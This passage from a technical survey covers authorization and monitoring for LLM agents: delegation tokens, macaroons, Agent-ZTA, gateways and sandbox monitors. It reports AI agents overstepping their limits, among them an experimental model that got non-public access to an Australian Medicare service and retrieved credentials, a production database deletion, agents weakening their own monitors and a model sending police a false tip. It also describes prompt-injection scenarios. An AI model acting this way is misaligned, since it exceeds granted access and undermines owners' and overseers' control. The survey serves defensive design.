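*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) covers 25,207 runs with 13 models, again without an attacker. A rule-based check, not another language model, determined whether the agent had gone beyond its permitted data, tools, objective or time. The most common failure was collecting too much data early in a run. A separate cluster of violations appeared later, when agents expanded the task or continued past its end. A periodic check may happen only after the agent has collected the data, and a check at login happens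 before the later violations begin. The test excludes tasks that every agent handled correctly without difficulty and tasks that left no way to comply, so it cannot show how often agents overstep in everyday use.

Even a model with a suitable low-privilege tool may choose a more powerful one. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) examines this choice in eleven models, using tasks confirmed to be possible with the weaker tools so that a model would not need the stronger ones. *FORTIS* (2026) identifies some ways this happens. When a request covers several items, a model may choose a tool that can change everything instead of using a narrower tool on each item in turn. It may also treat a missing optional feature as a reason to use a tool with more privileges.

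The results depend on how researchers define authority. *OverAct* (2026) compares the tools an agent calls in 720 episodes with the fewest it needs under a literal reading of the request. The paper does not claim that every extra call is harmful or unwelcome, and some users would want the agent to look a little further. For example, a person who asks for a meeting "when everyone is free" might be pleased that the agent also checked the train times, or object to its reading their travel bookings.

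*LEANGUARD* (2026) tests a system that checks agents' calls against formal rules, partly in simulated customer service. The system blocked 572 calls for lack of authorization, including 338 that would have changed something without the customer's confirmation and 268 that concerned a booking or other resource the customer did not own. It blocked another 411 because they came at the wrong time, mostly before the agent had authenticated the customer or read the relevant record. These counts of blocked calls do not give a failure rate. But whether a customer has confirmed a change can be known only during the conversation, after any login check.

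### The Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI asked an experimental model to find how much the Australian government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the model was supposed to use published statistics, but it had trouble finding the figures and gained non-public access to a statistics service for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. There it ran commands, retrieved internal files and credentials, and wrote files. OpenAI says it has found no evidence that the model accessed anyone's medical records.

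OpenAI acknowledges in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that its models were not authorized to access the sites in this way. The model was part of internal training and evaluation and lacked some of the safeguards in OpenAI's public products. OpenAI had not required an access decision before the model went from searching for published figures to using a government system.

The Australian government had never given the model access to the non-public part of the service, so this was not a case of an outdated login decision. OpenAI's account mentions no hostile instruction. The model was still looking for the original statistics when it overstepped, so checking its stated goal would not have revealed a problem.

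The delay was also much longer than those CAEP is meant to reduce. A CAEP signal can cancel access within seconds, but only once someone knows there is something to report. OpenAI discovered the access in mid-August, about two months later, when it reviewed earlier activity after another incident. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Australia received no notice until 10 September, and that its investigation would examine why government systems had not detected the breach.

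OpenAI also found that its agents had queried a Victorian health agency's reporting system. OpenAI says it is unclear how much of the information should have been accessible, because that depends on the agency's policies. A system may answer requests that its owner did not mean to allow, and an agent that tries many routes to an answer will probably find such gaps more often than a person who tries only two.

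### Is least privilege the answer?

Some researchers see these cases as failures to apply zero trust, not as evidence against it. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) describes the gap between what agents can do and what they should do as an authorization problem, "not an alignment problem". In this view, agents are like web services before OAuth, when there was no standard way to delegate limited access. Rose and colleagues already call for least privilege and continual re-evaluation, so organisations should apply both to agents. Khan and Syed (2026) make a related point in *Agent-ZTA* about a check that considers only the calling agent and its permissions. If the check allows a call because it has no information that another agent has been compromised, it is missing an input but is not inherently insecure.

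PocketOS is good evidence for this reply. Railway already offered tokens limited to one project or to one environment within it. A token that worked only in staging could not have deleted the production database. Abdelwahab acknowledges that Railway had not made the right choice obvious, and that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the job required.

The reply also fits the Medicare case fairly well. OpenAI has since blocked live internet access in these research environments and gives its models stored copies of web pages instead. These copies are usually enough for a model that needs only published statistics, although they may be out of date.

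Attribution is largely solved in principle, since organisations already give programs separate identities. The hard part is persuading people to use these identities, because lending an agent their own login is quicker.

Least privilege reduces the harm a fast agent can do by limiting what each call can do. An agent with read access to 20 records cannot copy 18,000, even if nobody revokes its token for an hour. But if its task involves thousands of records, the organisation also needs limits on rate or volume, which it has to set without a reliable history of normal use.

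Narrow permissions limit the damage from prompt injection but do not restore the agent's original purpose. A mail assistant with no access to the company's bank cannot make a payment for an attacker, but it can still hide an email about a deadline, because sorting mail is its job. *Before the Tool Call* cites an exercise in which agents disclosed social security numbers after someone changed a single verb in the request. A rule against the disclosure would have helped only if its author had anticipated that agents with a legitimate reason to read the numbers might also send them to the wrong person.

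The missing baseline matters less if permissions closely match the task, since the system can then enforce the task's limits without judging whether the agent's behaviour is unusual. But the organisation again faces Booth and colleagues' question of how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict. It can start with few permissions and add more when the agent requests them. Each addition then requires another decision during the session, often by a user who wants the work finished.

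Least privilege is weakest against the salary leak. The payroll employee needs to read salaries and write to suppliers, so the least access that lets her do her job includes both. The company could use one agent for salaries and another for outside email, but the separation fails when a task requires information to pass between them. The company could instead restrict where salary data may go. This is still a form of least privilege, but it applies to the data as it moves and can't be written as a list of the tools each agent may use.

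## Passing authority down a chain of agents, 2025–2026

Narrow permissions protect a file only if they reach the system that guards it, and an agent's request may pass through several other agents on the way. Suppose Ana, who works in human resources, may read HR files, edit them and send mail. She asks a planning agent for a report on staff turnover and allows it to read files and send mail, but not to edit. The planner gives the reading to a summarising agent, which may only read:

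| | Rights |
|---|---|
| Ana | read, edit, send |
| Planner | read, send |
| Summariser | read |

Ana's authority reaches the summariser through a series of handoffs called a delegation chain. Authority may shrink along the chain but never grow, a rule called attenuation. When the summariser requests a file, the HR database needs evidence that the request is made on Ana's behalf and that the summariser is only allowed to read.

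### Exchanging one token for another

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, standardised a way to exchange one access token for another. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, published it as RFC 8693 in January 2020. In Ana's case, an agent sends the issuer a token that represents her, along with the name of the service it needs to call and the access it needs. The issuer returns a new token for that service if its rules allow the exchange. In one of the standard's examples, the new token lasts only a minute.

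The new token can be for either impersonation or delegation. An impersonation token names only Ana, so the HR database cannot distinguish the agent's request from hers. A delegation token also names the agent acting for her. To get a delegation token, the agent must also send a token with its own identity, and the issuer still decides whether to name both parties.

After two steps, the summariser's token might contain this, in simplified form:

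```
{
  "sub": "ana",
  "scope": "hr.read",
  "act": {
    "sub": "summariser",
    "act": { "sub": "planner" }
  }
}
```

The top-level `sub` identifies the person whose authority the agents are using, and `scope` lists the permitted access. The outer `act`, short for actor, identifies the agent now using the token. The `act` nested inside it identifies the previous agent, and a longer chain would have more nested `act` fields.

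Jones and colleagues require a service to base access decisions only on the token's top-level contents and the current actor. They call the earlier actors in the inner layers "informational only". A database that follows the standard can refuse the request because of Ana or the summariser, but not because the planner is listed in an inner layer. The planner's name is included for people who later investigate what happened.

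The nested `act` entries would be a poor basis for decisions anyway, because they identify the agents but not the limits on each agent's authority. An expiry time has no meaning inside `act`, and the planner's entry does not show that the planner could read and send. The database therefore cannot check that the summariser received less authority than the planner had. It has to rely on the issuer, and the standard suggests restricting a token's scope but does not require each new token to be narrower than the last.

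Revocation is also unsolved. A token exchange is a one-time event that creates no close link between the old token and the new one, so if an administrator revokes the planner's token, the summariser's may keep working until it expires. Jones and colleagues accept that passing revocations on to the new token may be desirable, but leave it to each implementation.

The nest also records only the links back to Ana. The planner's token lists Ana and the planner, but not the summariser to which the planner later gave work. If the summariser is compromised, the planner may be relying on a poisoned summary, and a mail server cannot detect this from the planner's token.

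### Credentials that can only shrink

An older family of credentials lets the holder narrow a token without going back to the issuer. Researchers at Google introduced macaroons, the best-known example, in 2014. A macaroon contains a list of conditions and a message authentication code (MAC), a short value that only someone with the right secret key can compute. Each new condition uses the previous code as its key:

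σ₀ = MAC(K, token identifier)

σ₁ = MAC(σ₀, "read or send only")

σ₂ = MAC(σ₁, "read only")

K is a secret that the HR database shares with the issuer. The planner receives the first condition and σ₁. It adds "read only", computes σ₂, and gives the summariser both conditions and σ₂, but not σ₁. The summariser can add another condition, such as limiting access to a particular folder, but it cannot remove "read only", because that would require σ₁, which it cannot compute from σ₂. The database recomputes the sequence of codes from K and allows the request only if the final code matches the one it received and the request meets every condition.

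A service that can check a macaroon can also create one, since it holds K. This is acceptable inside one company but awkward between companies. A later design, Biscuit, uses public-key signatures, so a service can check a token without being able to issue one. Biscuit's conditions are written as rules in Datalog, a simple logic language. UCAN, another successor, nests whole signed tokens inside one another, so tokens grow large when the chain is long.

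The database can now read every limit in the chain, which RFC 8693 does not offer. But the token is fixed when the planner hands it over, so it cannot reflect later events. A service can keep a list of cancelled tokens, and in Biscuit, cancelling a block also disables every token derived from it. Cancelling the planner's block therefore stops the summariser too, but the planner can continue if only the summariser's block is cancelled.

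### Drafts for agents

Several groups are trying to adapt these credentials to AI agents. Most of the proposals are Internet-Drafts, working documents that the IETF hosts for up to six months at a time. Anyone can submit one, and hosting does not mean endorsement.

*Agent Identity Protocol (AIP)*, an individual IETF draft by Prakash, combines an agent's identity, its limits and the delegation history in one token. It uses an ordinary signed token for a single step and, for longer chains, a Biscuit token to which each agent adds a block. It also specifies how to send these tokens over the Model Context Protocol and over Agent2Agent, a protocol for communication between agents. Singla has submitted a different draft with the same title, so a supplier that advertises support for "AIP" could mean either. Singla's draft relies on decentralised identifiers, which let an agent prove its identity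 without a central identity provider.

Designers also disagree about how a service should check the limits. *InterSAGE* (2026), a preprint on a competing protocol, objects that Prakash's design requires a Datalog engine to evaluate rules at every step. InterSAGE instead signs an agent's maximum rights into its identity credential and narrows them by set intersection. If the planner tried to give the summariser reading and editing, the result would be

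{read, send} ∩ {read, edit} = {read}

so the attempt to add editing would have no effect. Intersection is simpler to check, though a Datalog rule can more easily express a limit that depends on circumstances, such as allowing access only while a case is open.

Other drafts keep RFC 8693 and try to make its nested actor claims more useful. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to represent actors across different types of OAuth token. The draft was due to expire on 1 November 2026 unless renewed.

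The draft *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) gives each workflow an identifier that stays the same through every exchange. It adds an agent to the chain only when that agent acts towards another party. Under the draft's "declared" profiles, a service relies on the issuer's account of the chain, while under its "verified" profiles, each agent signs its own step and every new signature builds on those before it.

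Either kind can reveal the full chain, a selected part of it, or only the current actor, which makes six profiles. A bank might hide its internal agents from an outside payment service. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that a service cannot base decisions on earlier actors if the profile hides them. The draft dates from June 2026 and expires on 17 December. Judging by its name, no IETF working group has adopted it. A full set of valid signatures would show that the summariser took part in Ana's report, but the signatures would look the same if someone had hijacked the summariser a minute earlier.

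### Delegated authority and usable authority

Khan and Syed's preprint addresses this problem. Their model, Agent-ZTA, is separate from the similarly named Agentic-ZTA, in which some agents can veto a request. Khan and Syed distinguish the authority an agent received, Dᵢ, from the authority it may exercise now, Eᵢ(t), where i is the agent and t the time. If Cⱼ is the set of rights passed on at step j, an agent at the end of a chain with k steps can have at most

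Dᵢ ⊆ C₁ ∩ C₂ ∩ … ∩ Cₖ

This is ordinary attenuation. The new part is the calculation of what the agent may use at a given moment. In simplified notation,

Eᵢ(t) = Dᵢ ∩ M(t) ∩ Kᵢ(t)

M(t) is the set of operations currently allowed on the agent's branch, the part of the workflow to which its request belongs. Kᵢ(t) is the set of operations the organisation's rules allow, given the condition of the agent and of any agents above it that matter for the operation. An intersection can only remove rights, so no security report can raise Eᵢ(t) above Dᵢ, and an agent that recovers can regain at most the rights it was originally given.

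Each agent's recorded condition is normal, degraded, compromised or unavailable. Each branch is in normal, restricted or "jail" mode. In jail mode, an agent might be able to read approved diagnostic material but not write, publish or delegate further. The mode changes only what the agent is authorized to do, so isolating the running program requires a separate sandbox.

For each request, the components work through six steps:

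1. The enforcement point intercepts the request, and the decision point verifies the agent and its chain.
2. The decision point refuses any operation outside Dᵢ.
3. It selects the agents higher in the chain whose condition matters for this operation.
4. It reads the latest accepted reports about them and about the branch. If a required report is missing or too old, it refuses the request.
5. It applies the branch's mode and the restrictions that follow from the reports.
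6. The enforcement point executes the operation only if the decision point permits it. The next request needs a new decision.

When an agent is reported as compromised, the organisation's rules can restrict both the agents below it, which take instructions from it, and its parent agent, which may rely on its results. For the parent, the model marks only the dependent task for reassessment and does not treat the parent as compromised everywhere.

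### When Ana's summariser is compromised

Suppose Ana's planner is working on two tasks, the turnover report and a set of holiday reminders that do not involve the summariser. At 10:20 a monitoring system reports that the summariser has followed an instruction hidden in an HR file. Khan and Syed let each organisation decide how to respond, so the two rules in this example are invented. The first bars a compromised agent from taking any action. The second puts any task that used the agent's results into restricted mode, which permits reading but not sending.

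| | Delegated | Before the report | After, on the turnover report | After, on the reminders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | her own rights | read, edit, send | read, edit, send | read, edit, send |
| Planner | read, send | read, send | read | read, send |
| Summariser | read | read | none | not involved |

On the turnover report, the two agents' rights are now

E(summariser) = {read} ∩ {read} ∩ ∅ = ∅

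E(planner) = {read, send} ∩ {read} ∩ {read, send} = {read}

where ∅ is the empty set. No credential has expired, and neither agent's delegated rights have changed. A mail server that checked only the planner's token would still accept a message from it, even if the poisoned summary had persuaded the planner to send salaries to an outsider.

The new decision cannot recall mail that the planner sent before 10:20. The planner may also have already read the poisoned summary. If one running copy of its language model handles both tasks, the hostile text could influence the reminders, which the planner is still allowed to send. The separation of branches applies only to permissions, so the organisation would have to run the tasks in separate copies or restrict both.

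The result could be worse if the planner were compromised and the summariser were not. In Khan and Syed's illustration, a problem higher in the chain stops an agent from writing but not from reading. Ana's summariser only reads, so the rule would not restrict it, and it would keep sending summaries of confidential files to the compromised planner. An HR department would need a stricter rule for reading than this one.

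Khan and Syed did not implement Agent-ZTA or measure anything. Their table of six cases shows what the rules would decide, for example when a degraded agent is not in the requesting agent's chain. They state five security properties, including that usable authority never exceeds delegated authority and that a restriction on one branch does not affect an unrelated branch. Most of these properties follow almost directly from the intersections. Khan and Syed assume accurate records of the chain, trustworthy decision and enforcement components, and no way to bypass the enforcement point.

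There are no figures for how many attacks Khan and Syed's model would contain or how much delay it would add. They carefully specify what a decision point needs to know about the chain of agents, but no one has tested whether their design works better than an existing policy engine with the same information.

### A graph of people, agents and scopes

*Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026), a preprint from a Huawei research centre in Germany, proposes storing the chain in a central graph. It uses relationship-based access control, which lets a person open a document if a series of recorded relations connects the person to it. For example, Ana may open a file because she belongs to a group that can view the folder containing it. The implementation uses OpenFGA, an open-source program modelled on Google's authorization system Zanzibar.

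Most organisations already have such rules for people. Ibrahim and Li's composition step adds agents without rewriting those rules. A designer chooses which permissions agents may inherit, which people can delegate them, and whether the permissions pass from a folder to its contents. The step then adds relations for agents, sessions and scopes. A session here is one running instance of an agent, and a scope is an area of work, such as a project or department. For each chosen permission on a resource,

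new access = old access ∪ (agents active in the scope ∩ agents delegated by someone with old access)

The step keeps all the existing rules. It also requires that the people who start a chain already hold the permission, and that no agent counts as a person.

For Ana, the designer could extend to agents her rights to read HR files and send mail, but not her right to edit. The planner would have sessions in both the HR and mail scopes, and the summariser only in the HR scope. This reproduces the rights in the example, but only because the designer arranged the scopes that way.

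Ibrahim and Li prove two main results. First, adding the overlay does not change what any existing person may do. Second, an agent has access only if some person has the same permission, a valid chain leads from that person to the agent, and the agent is active in a suitable scope. An agent therefore loses access once no combination of person, chain and session meets these conditions.

The proof does not establish that rights shrink at each step. The basic delegation link connects two parties without listing actions. If the designer also extended the editing permission to agents, both of Ana's agents could edit HR files, because Ana may edit them, a delegation chain leads from her to each agent, and both agents are active in the HR scope. The theorem would still hold in that case. A designer can prevent this by putting conditions on the links. Ibrahim and Li describe agents with separate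 delegations for reading documents and changing code, but they leave a formal treatment of attenuation to future work.

The rule can also be satisfied by any suitable chain, even if the current task doesn't rely on it. Suppose Ana and Ben use the same summariser, but Ben may not read HR files. While Ana's delegation and the summariser's HR session are active, the rule as written would let the summariser read her files during Ben's task, making it a confused deputy. Giving Ana and Ben separate summarisers would prevent this. Agent-ZTA prevents it by tying each request to a particular chain and not allowing permissions from different chains to be combined.

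In the graph, an administrator can revoke access down the chain by deleting the link from Ana to the planner. Both agents then fail their next check, and nobody has to find and cancel their tokens. If Ana has also delegated directly to the summariser, it can still read through that link. Nothing passes up the chain automatically, so after the report at 10:20 the planner could keep sending mail until a person or a monitoring system ended its session in the mail scope.

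### What the graph costs

Ibrahim and Li measured the extra work with synthetic data based on Google Drive and Slack. They ran 1,000 operations in each of 13 scenarios on one computer with 16 GB of memory. The table gives the smallest and largest scenarios of each kind. A ratio of 1.30 means a check took 30 per cent longer with the overlay.

| Scenario | Stored relations, before and after | Median check, ratio | Mean check, ratio | Median write |
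|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest Drive | 120 and 150 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 5.15 ms |
| Largest Drive | 766,600 and 786,300 | 1.30 | 2.20 | 9.42 ms |
| Smallest Slack | 90 and 120 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 4.50 ms |
| Largest Slack | 373,300 and 386,700 | 1.22 | 2.16 | 5.23 ms |

The median check took less than 7 milliseconds in every scenario, too short a delay for an employee waiting for an agent to notice. But in the largest scenarios the mean time more than doubled while the median rose by less than a third, so a minority of checks must have become much slower. The total wait for an agent that makes thousands of calls in sequence depends on the mean. Memory use with the overlay ranged from 5 per cent lower to 20 per cent higher than without it.

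The comparison is slightly uneven because the runs without the overlay contained only checks, while one in five operations with it added a new delegation and session. This probably reflects how people would use the system, but it doesn't separate the overhead of a larger graph from the overhead of updating it. The chains were also short, with at most two further agents after the first, so the results provide little evidence about a workflow in which ten agents delegate to one another.

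### Chains that cross companies

Ibrahim and Li assume one central authority that every agent can reach. But Ana's summariser might belong to a supplier with its own identity provider, rules and monitoring. SpruceID's *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026), a response to Booth and colleagues' paper on agent identity, argues that companies need common credential formats and registries of trusted issuers before they can check one another's agents. It adds that existing standards, including OAuth, do not fully cover delegation chains. SpruceID sells credential technology, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the gaps in RFC 8693 support it.

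Shared formats would let Ana's employer verify who issued the summariser's credential, but the employer would still depend on the supplier to report a compromise. The supplier might find out late or hesitate to tell a customer. CAEP events could carry such a report between companies if both had set up a stream and agreed on what it covers. If the supplier used a profile that shows only the current actor, Ana's employer might not discover that the summariser had passed the files to another agent.

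An agent can also acquire authority from outside the chain. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, describe an agent that may spend $20 on one read-only computing service. The order, price and delivery are correct, but the service comes with an administrator's credential. Attenuation does not protect against this, because the agent did not derive the credential from anything its user gave it.

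Zhu and Wang propose keeping each new resource in quarantine until a component has established what the resource can actually do and decided whether the task may use it. Their reference rules accepted all 20 harmless test sequences and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. Zhu and Wang chose the sequences themselves, so the test shows that the rules behave as designed but doesn't measure how often real purchases carry excess authority.

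### False alarms and missing reports

When an alarm about one agent restricts others, a mistake also stops more work. In a constructed example, a planner uses ten agents on a task, and each has a 1 per cent chance of triggering a false alarm. If the alarms are independent and any of them stops the planner from sending mail, the chance of an unnecessary interruption is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6 per cent

Without upward propagation, a false alarm would stop only the agent concerned, and the planner could perhaps give its work to another. An attacker who cannot steal data might also trigger alarms to halt a competitor's agents.

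An organisation can limit the damage by choosing which agents matter for which operations. Ana's employer might stop the planner from sending mail after an alarm about the summariser, but ignore one about an agent that only formats the report. Khan and Syed warn that broad rules block legitimate work and narrow ones miss important dependencies. For instance, the formatting agent could insert a hostile instruction into the final text.

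The system must also keep current records for agents that may exist for only a few seconds. In Ibrahim and Li's test, each update added three relations, linking the agent to a person, a new session and a scope. Agent-ZTA needs the chain, the condition of each relevant agent, the state of the branch and the age of every report. Longer chains can therefore require more lookups for a single request, and any lookup can fail.

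If a request needs five reports, each independently available 99.9 per cent of the time, Agent-ZTA's default would wrongly refuse about 0.5 per cent of requests, or 90 an hour for an agent that makes five calls a second. The organisation could accept older reports for reading but require fresh ones for sending mail. Ana's work would then stop less often, but a compromised summariser could keep reading HR files until its last good report became too old.

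## Where the checks on an agent's actions are placed, 2025–2026

Khan and Syed assume that no request can bypass the enforcement point. James Anderson described the requirements for such a mechanism in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), a report for the US Air Force. His "reference monitor" must check every access a program makes, be tamper-proof, and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation restates the first requirement.

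AI agents make these requirements hard to meet. An agent with a mail tool may also be able to run programs, and a short program can contact the mail server directly. An agent that can edit files on its machine may be able to change the settings of the software that checks it. Nobody can test a large language model completely, so instructing it to obey a rule is no substitute for a reference monitor.

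A policy engine also falls short of Anderson's standard, because it relies on inventories, identity services and threat reports that are far too large to verify. The enforcement point can be much smaller, because it only has to hold a request, obtain a decision and carry it out. Designers still have to choose where to put it in the mediating layer, the components between an agent and the things it can act on.

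### NIST's four layouts, applied to AI agents

NIST's 2020 guide describes four layouts for enforcement. It uses the word "agent" for a program that runs on a device and requests connections, but each layout has a rough equivalent for AI agents.

In the layout from the HR database example, a program on the laptop works with a gateway directly in front of the resource. For an AI agent, the software that runs the model would replace the laptop program, and each tool would have its own gateway. This layout gives the smallest zones of trust, but the organisation must control both the machine that runs the agent and the entrance to every resource.

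The enclave layout puts one gateway in front of a group of resources, such as a data centre, often because the applications are too old to have their own gateways. A Model Context Protocol server that offers twenty functions of an old finance system similarly acts as one gateway to all of them. Rose and colleagues warn that subjects may be able to see resources in the enclave that they have no right to use. This visibility matters more for an agent that tries many routes to an answer than for an employee who opens one application.

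With a portal, every request goes through a single entrance and the subject's device needs no special software. Rose and colleagues recommend this layout for employees' own devices, and it would also suit an agent run by a supplier. The organisation learns little about the device making the request, so it may not be able to tell which model is running or what that model has read. Attackers can also find the portal and flood it with traffic.

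The last layout runs approved applications in a sandbox, an isolated compartment such as a container or virtual machine. Rose and colleagues wanted the sandbox to protect the application from a laptop that might be infected, but with AI agents it mainly protects the laptop and the network from the application. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from August 2026, suggests running local agents in a tightly controlled container, where they can run code but reach little else.

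### What each check can take into account

In practice, an organisation can check an agent's actions in four places:

| Place | Information available | Information missing | Actions that never reach the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's own program | The user's request, the conversation, the proposed call and perhaps the origin of its data | What the service will do with the call | Actions by other programs the agent has started |
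| A tool gateway | The agent's identity, the tool, the arguments and the result | The task, unless the agent's program supplies it | Direct network connections, shell commands and local tools |
| The sandbox and its outgoing connection | Files opened, programs started, addresses contacted and amounts of data | The purpose of an action and usually the contents of encrypted traffic | What a remote service does after a permitted request |
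| The resource | The account, the exact operation and the current data | The task and the origin of the arguments | Use of data the agent has already copied |

The agent's own program has the best information about the task, because it holds the user's request and everything the model has read. It can therefore block outgoing mail during a task that only involves reading. Checking actions there also adds little delay, since the program doesn't have to contact another machine.

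This check is weak because it runs alongside the agent it is supposed to control. NIST says that companies often install agents on an employee's own computer, under the employee's account, with credentials in local files. Such an agent could write a script that reads a credential and contacts the service directly. The checking program would check the call that started the script, but not the requests the script makes.

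Two security suppliers make similar points. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive at Mitiga, says that agents have weakened their own monitors. It advises organisations to treat an agent's account of its actions as a claim and to keep the evidence elsewhere. MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight* quotes Felipe Fernandez of Fortinet Federal as saying, "You can't expect the model to protect itself." He recommends a gateway outside both the agent and the model. Fortinet sells security products, but his advice also follows from Anderson's requirement that nobody can tamper with the check.

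### One call through a gateway and a resource

A tool gateway is a server that receives an agent's tool calls and forwards the ones it allows. When the calls use the Model Context Protocol, the gateway can work as a proxy. The agent connects to it as it would to an ordinary tool server, and the gateway connects to the real servers.

Suppose an agent is repairing a credential problem in a staging environment, as in the PocketOS case, and proposes to delete a storage volume called `vol-7`. In this constructed version, the company has a gateway and the hosting service makes its own check:

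1. The agent's software sends the call to the gateway, along with the agent's identity and an identifier for the task.
2. The gateway authenticates the agent and queries the policy engine. The task allows deletions in staging, so the engine accepts this kind of call.
3. The engine examines the arguments. The name `vol-7` doesn't show whether the volume belongs to staging or production.
4. The gateway obtains a token that lasts one minute and covers only deletions in staging. It adds the token to the call without revealing it to the agent.
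5. The hosting service verifies the token and looks up the volume. `vol-7` belongs to production, so the service refuses the deletion.
6. The gateway logs the call and the refusal, then reports the refusal to the agent.

Only the hosting service had reliable information about the volume. But suppose the volume belonged to staging and the user had asked the agent only to read some logs. If the agent called the hosting service directly with an ordinary staging token, the service would let it delete the volume, because the service has no information about the task. The gateway would refuse the call in step 2.

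NIST names several standards that could help with these steps. AuthZEN gives enforcement points a common way to query a decision point. Rich Authorization Requests let software request permission for a specific action, rather than a broad OAuth scope such as "manage volumes". Transaction Tokens, which are still in development, would carry the context of a request through a chain of calls. The hosting service could then base its decision on the task as well as the volume, but only if it could interpret the token.

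Erik P's individual submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, proposes a related enforcement point between agents and their tools. It would tie each authorization to a fingerprint of the approved model, surrounding software, tool list and settings, and any change to these would cancel the authorization. This would stop someone from secretly replacing the model. However, a malicious email could hijack an agent without changing any of these components, so the fingerprint would still be valid.

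### What a gateway costs

A gateway can keep credentials out of the agent's reach, but it also creates a new store of secrets. An intruder who takes over the gateway may be able to use every tool behind it, which is worse than taking over one agent. NIST recommends short-lived tokens and methods such as DPoP, which requires the sender to prove that it holds a private key, so someone who copies a token from a log cannot use it without the key. But an intruder who controls the gateway probably controls its keys too, so an organisation may want separate gateways for its most sensitive tools.

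Like the policy engine, the gateway is also a single point of failure, and running several copies creates more places to protect.

Delay depends mostly on how many calls the agent makes in sequence. Bradatsch and colleagues measured 126 milliseconds per decision with cached attributes. At that rate, an agent that makes 200 calls in sequence would wait about 25 seconds if each call is checked once, or 50 seconds if each is checked twice. This hardly matters for a report that runs overnight, but a customer waiting for a reply would notice.

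Incomplete coverage is harder to fix. A gateway checks every action only if the agent has no other route to the resource. The organisation therefore has to remove credentials that work without the gateway and block other outgoing connections. The gateway can't do this alone, because direct connections to the internet bypass it.

### The sandbox and its outgoing connection

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency and CISA published practices for incidents that occur while companies train or evaluate agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that the agencies recommend single-use machines, a strict list of permitted network addresses, and a monitored gateway for all connections. They also tell companies to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations often.

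A list of addresses limits where an agent can connect but not what it does there. For example, an agent that may upload code to a shared repository could also upload salary data. Li and colleagues point out that data can also leave through the connection to the language model. An agent can put a confidential file in a prompt, and the encrypted traffic looks like any other request to the model. The organisation could decrypt and inspect the traffic at its own gateway, but that gateway would then handle all the confidential text that the agents send.

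The agencies' practices call for monitoring the model, its surrounding software, the machine and the network. TechRadar criticises the practices for leaving out OAuth grants and access tokens. The criticism is fair for companies that use agents in cloud services, where an agent might use a token to change thousands of records without starting an unusual program on its own machine. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents, though, and may be less complete as advice for others.

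### Monitoring agents on a supercomputer

AEGIS, the system that Li and colleagues built for shared supercomputers, checks a running agent's actions against the profile of permitted behaviour described earlier. A monitor on each machine uses eBPF, which runs small programs inside the Linux operating system, to record when the agent opens, reads or writes a file, connects to a network address, sends data or starts another program.

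Every second, the monitor signs a summary of this activity and sends it to a central verifier, a process Li and colleagues call "behavioral attestation". If the activity violates the profile, AEGIS can slow the agent down, remove its access to shared files, pause it, or end its job and revoke its credentials.

The verifier also compares agents with one another and can raise an alert if one writes to a shared location and another reads from it soon afterwards. This could expose a leak split between two agents.

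Li and colleagues ran four types of attack three times each on one machine, and AEGIS detected all of them. The reporting interval determined how quickly it did so:

| Interval between reports | Typical delay before detection | Verifier's share of processor time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 0.05 seconds | 0.439% |
| 1 second | 0.5 seconds | 0.039% |
| 10 seconds | 5 seconds | 0.0039% |

The delay is half the interval because the researchers started each attack midway between two reports. An attack that starts just after a report could run for almost the whole interval.

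At the one-second setting, the agents typically sent out between 50 and 519 bytes before detection. This is very little data, though it could include a password or an access key. The researchers' attacks used small messages, so other attacks could send more. A one-gigabit-per-second connection could transmit about 60 megabytes in half a second.

Li and colleagues compared AEGIS with simpler defences on four recorded attacks. An outgoing-data filter, a file audit and a strict sandbox each detected two, and a system that analysed each agent separately detected none. AEGIS missed one attack when they removed any one of four specialised parts: its limits on data volume, its detection of sensitive files, its comparison of agents or its list of known attack patterns. Its perfect score therefore depends partly on checks that match the attacks in the test.

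AEGIS raised no false alarms in 42 harmless actions across six kinds of work. Even if those actions were a random sample of ordinary use, the sample is so small that the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 7 per cent. The monitor slowed opening and reading files by 24 and 28 per cent in tests that did nothing else. Most jobs also do other work, so they would slow down less. In a simulation with 500 agents, the overhead was about 4 per cent.

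AEGIS detects a forbidden action after it has started, so it does not meet Anderson's requirement to check every access before allowing it. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest placing stronger checks in the request path for some resources. They also assume that the attacker doesn't control the operating system's core or the verifier, and say that their central verifier is not yet designed for thousands of machines.

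### The check closest to the effect

A check at the resource applies to any request that reaches it, whether the agent went through the gateway, wrote a script or found somebody else's token. The resource can also make an action less harmful. A gateway could have refused the PocketOS deletion, but only Railway could make such deletions reversible, which it later did.

The resource's log is also harder for an agent to alter than a log on the agent's own machine. TechRadar recommends using these logs to establish each agent's normal behaviour and detect departures from it. This might help a company whose agents run on a supplier's machines, because the supplier keeps the record of the agents' earlier steps.

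Some resources have to accept requests from strangers. Police who take tips from the public, for example, cannot require prior authorization from everyone who sends one. In July 2026, one of Anthropic's models sent the Philadelphia police a false tip that went undetected for 72 days, according to TechRadar. A check nearer the agent would have had a better chance of stopping the message, because it could have tested whether contacting the police was part of the task.

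### Resources that did not exist at the start

An organisation cannot list the permissions of a resource that the agent has not yet obtained. Zhu and Wang therefore add checks between the purchase of a resource and its first use.

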